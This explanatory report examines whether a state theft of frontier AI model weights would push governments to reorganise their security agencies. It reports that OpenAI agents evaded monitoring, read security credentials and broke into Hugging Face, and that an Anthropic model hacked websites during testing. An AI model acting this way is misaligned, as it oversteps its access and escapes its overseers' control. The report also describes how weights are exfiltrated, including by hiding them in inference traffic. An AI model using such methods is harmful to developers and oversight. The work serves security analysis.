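# Theft of frontier AI model weights by a foreign state as a potential security shock

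## What model weights are and what a security shock would be

Model weights are the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers of frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general ability at the time, often keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. In state theft, someone copies the weights without permission on behalf of a government, by hacking, through an insider or by getting physical access to the machines.

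Most discussion of such a theft concerns what the thief would do with the model. A separate question is how the victim's government would react, and in particular whether the discovery would be a security shock, meaning a sudden event that leads a government to change its security institutions faster than ordinary politics would.

### How one file holds a whole training run

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. In training, the developer's software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the weights encode patterns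 that make the predictions good.

A model's weights contain nearly everything the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), says they are the product of thousands of processor-years of computing, vast amounts of text, and researchers' improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

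*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, says the product of all this sits in "what amounts to a single computer file". RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and counted their size as a help to the defender, since a transfer that big is easier to spot or block. Still, a terabyte takes a little over two hours to cross an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second line. If the developer builds hardware that limits the outgoing flow to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about three months.

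Running the model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated in 2024 that it cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for about 16 trillion tokens, or some 12 trillion words. But *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government would handle AI-related threats, quotes RAND's researchers as saying, more cautiously, that the weights would give a thief the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost "in some (though not all) cases".

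According to RAND, an attacker who has stolen a model's weights needs only two other things to abuse them, computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is the arrangement of layers that the developer fixes before training, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The amount of computing power needed depends on the purpose. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price, so it would usually make no money by selling access to a stolen model. Running the same model for a few hundred government hackers would take much less computing power.

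The thief would also lack the means to make the next model. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, they generally hold back the training code and data. Someone who stole weights would be in much the same position as someone who downloaded them. They could train the model further and strip out its safeguards, but they could not repeat the original training. The staff who know what failed and why would still work for the victim. The stolen copy would also lose value over time as the developer built later versions. However, the thief could use it to train other models, without the limits that a company sets for its customers.

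### Four acts that people call model theft

The known examples of model weights being taken are leaks. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024, and did not attribute either leak to a foreign government.

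In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains another model on them, which copies abilities without copying weights. Developers routinely do this legitimately. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) and the FBI (the federal police) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models against the owners' terms.

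A thief can also take documents or code. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft in 2022, which RAND includes among its examples of breaches at well-defended organisations. Notes on training methods are far smaller than the weights and could help a rival build a better model, but nobody can run a model from them.

Finally, unauthorised use means using the model through the developer's own service in ways the developer forbids. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes people who tried to use the company's model Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could disrupt these operations because Claude was running on a service it controlled, but it would have no such power over a stolen copy.

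The categories overlap in practice. According to the three US agencies, the companies that distilled American models reached them through proxies that hid where the requests came from, which is also unauthorised use. RAND included distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights. Just Security, a law and policy site, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, on "theft via distillation". Calling distillation theft makes some sense, since the developer may lose part of its lead either way. But distillation takes millions of requests through the developer's own service and yields an imitation, while a theft of weights could take an afternoon and yield the model itself. Evidence about how a government reacts to distillation therefore applies only partly to the theft of weights.

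### RAND's five security levels

How hard the file is to steal depends on the developer's defences. RAND grades these from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers who try the same trick on everybody |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
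| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, of a kind that the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

State theft mainly concerns the top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are also where RAND's experts disagreed most. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that both companies are at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputes this.

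### What would make a theft a shock

A theft of model weights can be a security shock only if someone discovers it and it becomes public. The test is whether the developer or its government confirms on the record that the weights of a particular model left the developer's control. A newspaper story with anonymous sources would not be enough, though it might force a confirmation.

The theft of a model may never be detected or disclosed. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* describes one way for a developer to recognise its own model: train it to respond in a special way to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into the suspect model. This works if the thief publishes the model or sells access to it, but not if an intelligence service keeps it for its own staff, because the developer would be unable to query it. After discovering a theft, a company may stay silent for fear of losing customers, and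 a government may do so because it prefers to watch the thief. Even confidential reporting seems to be weak. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked trusted channels for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence second among the field's needs.

If the theft does become public, three conditions bear on whether it has the force of a shock.

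Clear attribution means that the victim's government openly names a foreign state as having carried out or ordered the theft, without qualifiers, and that its main domestic opponents and close allies do not seriously dispute the finding. The distillation advisory would fail this test. It names the companies firmly, but describes the Chinese state's involvement only as "Likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls well short of saying that the state directed them. Mantic's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a forecasting question about the years before 2030, uses a looser standard. It would accept an operation by Russian nationals if authoritative sources described the attackers as sophisticated, though it rules out false-flag operations and attackers who merely used Russian tools. A theft by a skilled Russian criminal gang could therefore qualify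 even if the Russian state's role remained unknown.

Measurable loss means harm in a unit that others accept: months of lead, money, or specific abilities that the thief has gained. Someone other than the victim must be able to check the figure and get roughly the same result. The cost of training the model does not count, because the developer still has the model. A specific ability may be the easiest loss to explain. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that US officials have revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic both developed software able to break certain encryption standards. If a foreign service stole a model with that ability, officials could describe the damage in one sentence, though they might not want to disclose it.

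Public alarm is widespread attention and worry that politicians notice and expect to be judged on. It exists if, within weeks of the disclosure, polls show that most people have heard of the theft and are worried about it, and legislators from more than one party raise it in hearings or campaigns. Worry among security specialists does not count, however intense.

Others might define these conditions differently, but it matters more that the conditions are judged separately from the government's response. If creating a new agency counted as proof of alarm, the claim that alarm leads to new agencies would be true by definition. The conditions may also not be met at the same time, because investigators can take months to name a state, and by then the public may have lost interest.

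### Three grades of response

Punishment is aimed at the thief. It includes indictments, sanctions, expulsions of diplomats, retaliation in kind and placement on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A government can punish the thief severely without changing any of its own agencies.

Hardening means new security rules or new spending within existing institutions. A law requiring developers to reach SL4 would count as hardening if an existing agency enforced it under powers it already had. So would a programme to give developers classified warnings about foreign hackers.

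Reorganisation means that the government creates, merges or splits an agency, or moves legal authority from one agency to another. It must change who is in charge, so a bigger budget or a new committee inside a department does not count. The three can occur together, and probably would after a serious theft. It is harder to say whether the response would go as far as reorganisation.

Most current expert proposals stop short of that. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Mehta quotes, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more about security, which is a call for hardening. The top priority in Gekker and colleagues' ranking is a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, and deterrence presumably rests in part on the threat of punishment. The rest of their top ten covers technical protections, audits, shared information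 and joint investment. None of the ten descriptions mentions a new agency. These proposals are weak evidence about what would happen after a theft, since people who rank priorities in advance face a different question from legislators who have to answer for a disaster.

### No confirmed case

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. None appears to have surfaced in the following year. On 5 December 2026, Mehta still described weight theft as something hackers could do.

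In 2026, the events closest to a state stealing model weights were break-ins by researchers. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in September during security testing. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that in October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to get into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that they did not reach its source code or weights. Both episodes show that outsiders can get inside these companies, but neither involved a state or model weights.

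The absence of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that none have happened. RAND noted that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before being discovered, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record is consistent with no thefts, with several that nobody has noticed, and with thefts that a government knows about and has kept secret.

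No government has yet reacted publicly to a confirmed theft of frontier model weights, so the evidence has to come from events that only partly resemble one. Records of past intrusions help show how long discovery takes and how firmly governments name the culprit. Prosecutions for stolen trade secrets show what a court will accept as proof that a foreign state backed an insider. Only old espionage cases show whether governments reorganise their agencies after a loss, but the spies in those cases did not take a working copy of a machine that its owner was still improving.

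## Theories and scenarios of how a theft would change security policy

Most bad news does not lead governments to change their institutions. Three political scientists help explain why a few events do. Thomas Birkland studied how an event gains politicians' attention, John Kingdon studied how that attention leads to a decision, and Amy Zegart studied why decisions about security agencies so often stop short of redesigning them.

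### Attention, decision and redesign

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland examined how the US Congress reacted to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He described a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or community, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at about the same time. Such an event gives people who want change evidence for their case and puts pressure on defenders of existing policy to justify it. Its effect on policy depends partly on whether an organised group uses it to press for change. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed an oil-spill liability law that it had debated for more than a decade. Hurricanes had no comparable lobby for prevention and did less to change the debate.

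The theft of a model fits Birkland's description only in part. The news would be sudden, a confirmed state theft would be the first of its kind, and people could easily read it as a sign of worse to come. But it would cause no physical damage or injuries, and the community most directly hurt would be a rich company. Officials would also probably know before the public did. Unlike an oil spill, a theft can be classified, so a government that learns of one early can prepare its response and choose when to announce it, or not announce it at all.

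Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He found that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Specialists refine their proposals for years whether or not anyone is asking for them, while elections and shifts in mood change what politicians will consider. Occasionally a policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or new people take office, and someone with a proposal presents it as a solution to a current problem. Windows tend to close quickly because attention moves on, officials feel that they have done something, or nobody has a workable proposal ready. If Kingdon is right, the policies a government adopts after a theft will depend heavily on which proposals people had already drafted.

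A recent AI incident shows part of this process. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported a legislative response on 23 July. The bill had backers in both parties, according to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. It would make the top AI firms build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley argued for a different remedy, making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, and senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

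The incident reached the agenda quickly and attracted at least two proposals, neither of which would reorganise any institution. The House bill would give an existing department a new power, which counts as hardening, and the liability proposal would work through the courts. After a Chinese theft, the argument about China's lead could support either restricting developers or leaving them free to work faster.

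Scott Alexander, an essayist who often writes about AI, says in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident all suggest that the public hates preparing for threats but loves reacting to them. He may be right, but he picked three events that drew a reaction, so they don't show how often a serious event draws none. His prediction is also about governments banning a technology in a panic, which they can do without changing any agency.

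Zegart's work gives reasons to expect this. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), she traced the origins of the CIA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Security Council. Voters seldom reward members of Congress for improving the organisation of intelligence, and few outside groups lobby for it. Presidents care more, but they have little time and many other uses for their political capital. The agencies care most, and each fights to keep its powers. An agency's original design therefore reflects a bargain among them, and it tends to last. In *Spying Blind* (2007), Zegart counted 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that commissions and studies had made in the decade before September 2001, of which the government had fully carried out 35.

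The 2001 attacks did lead to a new homeland security department and a new director of national intelligence, so resistance can give way. But those attacks killed thousands of people, and judging whether the loss of a secret can have a similar effect would require a comparison with past espionage cases. AI also differs from Zegart's cases because a wealthy outside industry has a great deal at stake. A developer might welcome federal help in guarding its weights but still fight an agency that could vet its staff or delay its releases.

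### From a theft to a reorganisation in five steps

The three theories can be combined into an argument that a theft would lead to reorganisation. It has five premises:

1. The theft becomes public.
2. The government credibly names a foreign state as the thief.
3. Someone can state the loss in terms that others accept.
4. The public is alarmed.
5. A reform of the agencies is ready, and no stronger interest blocks it.

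If all five hold, the argument goes, the government will reorganise its security agencies.

A theft might not be made public, because the people who find out first have the most reason to keep quiet. But it may not stay secret for long if a company's security team, its leaders and several agencies all know about it. A leak months later would still be less of a shock than an announcement, because officials could say they had already dealt with the problem.

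Attributing a theft to a state is difficult because the best evidence often comes from intelligence that the government does not want to expose, and the accused state will deny involvement. Mantic's forecasting question on Russian theft accepts attribution by a single US, British or EU agency, but an explicit denial by the victim, either of the theft or of Russia's part in it, weighs heavily against counting the case. The rule seems sensible, but it means a company worried about its reputation could cast doubt on its own government's accusation.

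The loss from a theft is hard to assess, partly because the thief may already have taken something more valuable than the weights. In *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe behind them would not help China much. He worried more at the time about the theft of algorithmic secrets, the research ideas that improve training, which he thought could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. A researcher can memorize such an idea and leave with it. If Aschenbrenner was right, a documented theft of weights may be a smaller loss than leaks of ideas that investigators cannot document.

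One confirmed theft would hardly shock some of the people who follow AI most closely, because they have long assumed that such theft is routine. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's assumption that China was already getting nightly downloads of all American AI research and code. A confirmed theft might shock the general public, but people would have to understand why copying a file matters when the original is still in place. In another essay from the same series, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that once Chinese infiltration of the labs became clear, every member of Congress and national security official would have a strong opinion about it. That prediction is only about officials, who could have strong opinions without any pressure from voters.

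Proposals for major reform already exist, but they may not suit the aftermath of a theft. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the proposal as a sign that the government may seek more control over AI. But the program is meant to win a race, and a theft would create demand for a plan to guard what the country already has. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also opposes such a program on national security grounds, arguing that satellites could easily spot the facility it would require, that a rival could attack it, and that China would not sit idle while the United States sought a monopoly on the technology.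 In a debate over how to respond to a theft, these opponents would be arguing against the most ambitious reform available.

### What multiplying the steps shows

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the five premises has a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all five hold is then 0.7 multiplied by itself five times:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

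So someone who finds every step likely should still expect at least one to fail, and should put the chance of reorganisation at about 17%. None of these probabilities comes from data, and the result is sensitive to them. It drops to 3% if each step has a 50% chance, and rises to 59% if each has a 90% chance. Each step would need a chance of about 87% for reorganisation to be as likely as not.

The condition "once the earlier ones have held" matters because one premise can make a later one more likely. A theft that the government has firmly pinned on a rival is more alarming than one with an unknown culprit, and alarm makes it harder for an agency to block a reform. Judging each premise on its own at 70% and then multiplying treats the five as unrelated. If they tend to hold or fail together, the probability that all five hold could be as high as 70%.

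The number of premises is also somewhat arbitrary. The last one combines two claims, that a reform is ready and that nobody blocks it. Splitting it into two steps at 70% each would lower the combined probability from 17% to 12% for the same scenario. Multiplying the probabilities is a useful check on a story in which everything seems to follow naturally, but I would not read 17% as a forecast.

### Acting without public alarm

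The chain above treats every condition as necessary. On a competing view, one condition can make up for the lack of another. An enormous loss might move a government even if the culprit was uncertain, and a firm accusation against a feared rival might be enough even if nobody could measure the damage. Above all, officials who know about a theft can act on it without waiting for the public. President Truman, for example, set up the NSA in 1952 with a classified memorandum. Kingdon's theory also allows for this, since a policy window can open just because new people take office.

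In the illustrative calculation, the public route fails in 83% of cases. If officials reorganised quietly in a fifth of those cases, the total would double from about 17% to roughly a third. If they did so in one in twenty, it would rise by only four percentage points. The disagreement between the two views therefore depends largely on how often governments redesign their agencies in private.

Governments may rarely reorganise their agencies in response to a theft they keep secret. A president can move certain powers by order, but a new department with its own budget and legal authority generally needs Congress. Officials acting in secret would also find it much easier to put guards and investigators into a company than to merge two agencies that both object. A secret response would therefore probably lead to tighter security at AI companies more often than to reorganisation.

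### What happens after the theft in three scenarios

A scenario can show that each step in a path could plausibly follow from the one before, and it can bring out steps that a more abstract argument misses. It cannot show how likely events are to take that path, because its writers chose one story among many. Added detail can also mislead, since it makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written.

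*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed scenario of a weight theft. Chinese intelligence steals a model called Agent-2 from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. An AI system that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Everyone involved immediately concludes that a state was responsible.

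The White House then tightens its control over OpenBrain and adds military and intelligence staff to its security team. The President authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, which do little immediate damage, and both countries move military assets around Taiwan. By May, a defence contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on OpenBrain's models. In August the government wiretaps the company's employees and catches the last Chinese spy.

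By the definitions used here, all of this is punishment or hardening. The government does not create or merge any agencies, or take powers away from existing ones. Before the theft, a staffer had written a memo with options up to full nationalisation, but the President's advisers from the tech industry had warned that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and the administration still does not nationalise after the theft. The response comes from the small circle of officials who know about the theft, not from public alarm. The scenario is a fairly clear example of the quiet route and its limits.

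Attribution is the least developed part of *AI 2027*, which calls the signs of a state operation "unmistakable" and includes no investigation. The scale of an operation might distinguish a state from a criminal gang. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, follows RAND in giving a criminal group up to $1 million and about ten experienced people, and a top-priority state operation up to $1 billion and about 1,000. But scale alone would not distinguish one state from another, and in the scenario Russia is trying to steal the same model at the same time. Real investigators would have to rule Russia out before the President could retaliate against China.

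Dean is also more cautious about timing. He expects the US government to learn of the theft within a month, and a top-priority government effort to need about 12 months to raise the company's protection from SL3 to SL5. He says the government steps in partly because of the theft and partly because the models are becoming so useful. Even within the story, then, it is hard to attribute the whole response to the theft, especially as the President had already added security requirements to OpenBrain's contract before the weights were stolen.

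In *AI 2027*, Chinese planners must decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. They think they may get only one chance, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its security. If real intelligence services reason this way, they will save their best methods for a model worth the trouble, and the thefts that come to light may involve unusually valuable models.

In November 2025, the AI 2027 team said that 2027 had been its members' single most likely year for AGI at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario's assumption that the leading developer would be at SL3 by mid-2026 has held up reasonably well, since security reviews reported in 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level.

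Aschenbrenner's scenario involves the most extensive reorganisation of AI development. Writing in 2024, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to be a major trigger, alongside frightening demonstrations of what AI could do. He calls the discovery inevitable but does not say who would make it or how they would trace the infiltration to China. In his scenario, the leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

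Whether this would count as reorganisation depends on the legal form, which he leaves open. A new government body in command of the project would count. But he also suggests that the developers might have a relationship with the Defense Department like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, and even a very large contract need not change any agency.

Aschenbrenner models the speed of the change on the spring of 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. Unlike a theft of model weights, however, Covid was killing people in every state. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, is a weaker example of rapid change. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of a bomb, the government formed a committee and provided $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's research. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable.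 Officials had a credible warning about a hostile state and still took more than two years to begin a full-scale effort, in December 1941, which is closer to what Zegart would predict.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat espionage as a permanent part of the rivalry between the United States and China, in which each side can sabotage the other's most threatening AI projects and both know it. Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training runs, one step above ordinary spying on a developer's staff and below open cyberattacks on data centres. They don't describe anyone discovering a theft, and on tracing attacks they note only that some covert ones leave few obvious signs.

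They propose fairly modest changes. They consider security against a superpower implausible. It could take years of extreme focus, and it would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of the research staff at most US AI companies. They would rather protect weights from terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, through better staff vetting, mandatory penetration tests and shared threat intelligence. A government that accepted this reasoning would regard a Chinese theft as serious but expected, and would have little reason to rebuild its agencies. It might find that position hard to defend in public, because telling voters that the theft was always likely would do little to calm them.

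China may not need to steal any weights. In a post setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says Chinese developers are close to the American frontier because of their talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so it may emphasize that factor. Still, if China can stay close by these means, it has less reason to risk a theft that might provoke a drastic response.

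### Exercises and forecasts

In a tabletop exercise, people play the parts of governments and companies and decide how to respond to events. Repeating such exercises many times with different players could give a rough idea of how often a theft leads to each kind of response. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them, along with comments from more than 100 people, but it presents a single story that doesn't show how many exercises included a theft or what the players did next. Even a full count would cover only people who had agreed to spend a day thinking about AI and had no government agency of their own to defend, so officials might respond differently to a real theft.

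Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030, and he takes this as a sign that current security is far from adequate. Most respondents also thought a company would need government help to reach SL5. The respondents have relevant expertise, but people who attend such workshops are probably more worried than their colleagues. The polls helped shape the forecast behind *AI 2027*, so they are not independent evidence for it.

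Manifold, a public forecasting site that uses play money, has a market on the narrower question of whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic will disclose a theft of its model weights before 2027. In May 2026 the market put the probability at 41%. One trader, apparently an automated one, bet twice that this was too high, estimating the chance at about 25% the first time and 18% the second. It reasoned that an attacker must succeed and must take the weights rather than only code or documents, and that the victim must then be willing to announce the theft. It also cited the *AI 2027* security forecast, which it said placed the Chinese theft in 2027, after the market's deadline. Forecasters and scenario writers can therefore rely on each other's work, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems.

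The remaining forecasts come from very few people. In December 2024, six forecasters on Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* put the chance that a frontier developer's weights would be stolen or leaked before 2030 at roughly 60%, but a leak by a careless employee would count. Mantic's question on public attribution to a Russian actor stood at 50% in December 2025, but with only three traders this is very weak evidence. In September 2026, 14 forecasters on Metaculus' question about the Hugging Face incident gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken OpenAI weights, but no foreign state would have been behind that theft.

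All four questions concern whether weights will be taken or whether someone will say they were. None covers how a government would respond, a step the scenarios also mostly skip. Forecasters could estimate, for example, the probability that Congress would create or merge an agency within two years of a confirmed state theft.

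## Security reviews and intrusion records on detection, attribution and disclosure

Detecting a theft and tracing it to a state are old problems in computer espionage, so past intrusions are a useful guide to how a theft of model weights would unfold. None is known to have involved a frontier model, but they suggest that a capable state could probably steal a leading one today, and that the developer might find out late or from someone else. Most current law would let the developer keep the theft from the public.

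### How well the leading developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 study sorted 38 routes of attack into nine groups. Some would be familiar to any company, such as running malicious code, stealing passwords or bypassing access controls. Others involve entering the building, tampering with a supplier's products, or bribing or threatening staff. For each route, RAND estimated how likely attackers of different strengths were to succeed. Defending one route well achieves little, because a state that fails there can try another. RAND therefore recommended many overlapping measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

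Those estimates are now partly out of date. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee in June that AI agents can find previously unknown software flaws on their own. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Defenders can use the same agents, but weaker attackers can probably now carry out some operations that only a state could have carried out in 2024.

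The Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, which placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, relied on two unnamed people. According to Faisal, Anthropic objects that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. On its own, the report would be fairly thin evidence. But Anthropic had conceded much the same in its August risk report. It wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, along with state hackers who combine several unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers. This admission deserves more weight than the leak because companies seldom exaggerate their own weaknesses in public.

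Anthropic and OpenAI have both been tightening their defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that since April the company has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees.

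In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, announcing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve security. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks may be enough to close known gaps, but the *AI 2027* security forecast allowed 12 months for raising a developer from SL3 to SL5 with the government's full help.

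Stronger security could also slow down research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official whom Mehta quotes, says the companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. A developer that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't.

### Whether anyone would notice

Security firms call the time between a break-in and its discovery dwell time. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the median at 11 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2024. That figure is a poor guide to espionage because it includes ransomware attacks, which victims discover when the attackers demand payment. In September 2025, Google's analysts reported an average dwell time of 393 days in a campaign by suspected Chinese spies against American law firms, software providers and technology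 companies. Many victims no longer had logs going back that far, which made it hard to work out how the spies had got in.

Some intruders stay much longer. US agencies reported in 2024 that another Chinese group had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence went unnoticed for more than a year. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true averages are probably higher.

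A leading AI developer, however, presumably watches its systems more closely than a water utility does, so Microsoft may be a fairer comparison. In January 2024 it discovered Russian state hackers who had broken in about seven weeks earlier and had since read senior executives' email. Seven weeks is quick for detecting state espionage, but a thief with an unrestricted connection needs only hours to copy a terabyte.

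Someone other than the developer may also be the first to discover the theft. Mandiant reported that 57% of the victims in its 2024 cases first learned of the intrusion from somebody else, including the attackers. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key, a short secret code that let them pose as legitimate users, to read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed about a month after the spying began. The following year, the US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Weights are far larger than a key, so their theft should leave more traces, but a developer could still know that a foreign government has its model without knowing how the government obtained it.

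The 2026 incidents in which AI models broke or strayed out of their test environments were unplanned tests of the companies' security monitoring. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI traces the warning signs back to May, when an internal team saw agents passing messages to each other and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how the agents were communicating. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not connect them to the intrusion until 20 July.

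OpenAI's tools raised alarms, but people misread them. An intruder might also be able to interfere with the tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's internal systems, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which its model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and, in three incidents, hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. In a separate lapse, a setting meant for internal use turned off the safety filters and the logging of flagged conversations on Anthropic's contractor platforms for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026).

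These lapses make it harder to assume that a theft of weights would trigger an alert and that somebody would understand it in time, as happens in *AI 2027*. They occurred in test environments and on contractor platforms, which developers probably guard less closely than the systems that store weights, so they do not show that a theft would go unnoticed.

### What watching outgoing data can and cannot catch

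The size of the weights helps the defender less than it might, because a developer that sells access to its model already sends out a lot of data, often hundreds of gigabytes a day from a data centre, and a thief can try to hide the weights in that traffic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, distinguish three speeds of theft. A fast theft, spread across thousands of servers that each leak a small piece, may be over before a human can respond. A theft that takes days or weeks gives the security team time to step in. A theft that takes months or years may leave the thief with an obsolete model.

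Monitoring forces a thief to choose between moving quickly, at the risk of being seen, and moving slowly enough to escape notice. Rinberg and colleagues tried to slow down a thief who controls a server that answers customers' requests and hides pieces of the weights in the answers. In their defence, a separate, trusted computer checks whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer, since hidden data tends to push the wording away from what the model would normally write. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the share of traffic that a thief could use to under 0.5%. For a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day, that lengthens the theft from roughly one day to more than 200.

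That is a large improvement, but 200 days is only about half of the 393 days that the suspected Chinese spies stayed in their victims' networks on average. A thief who stayed that long could complete the theft, though the model would have lost some of its value by then.

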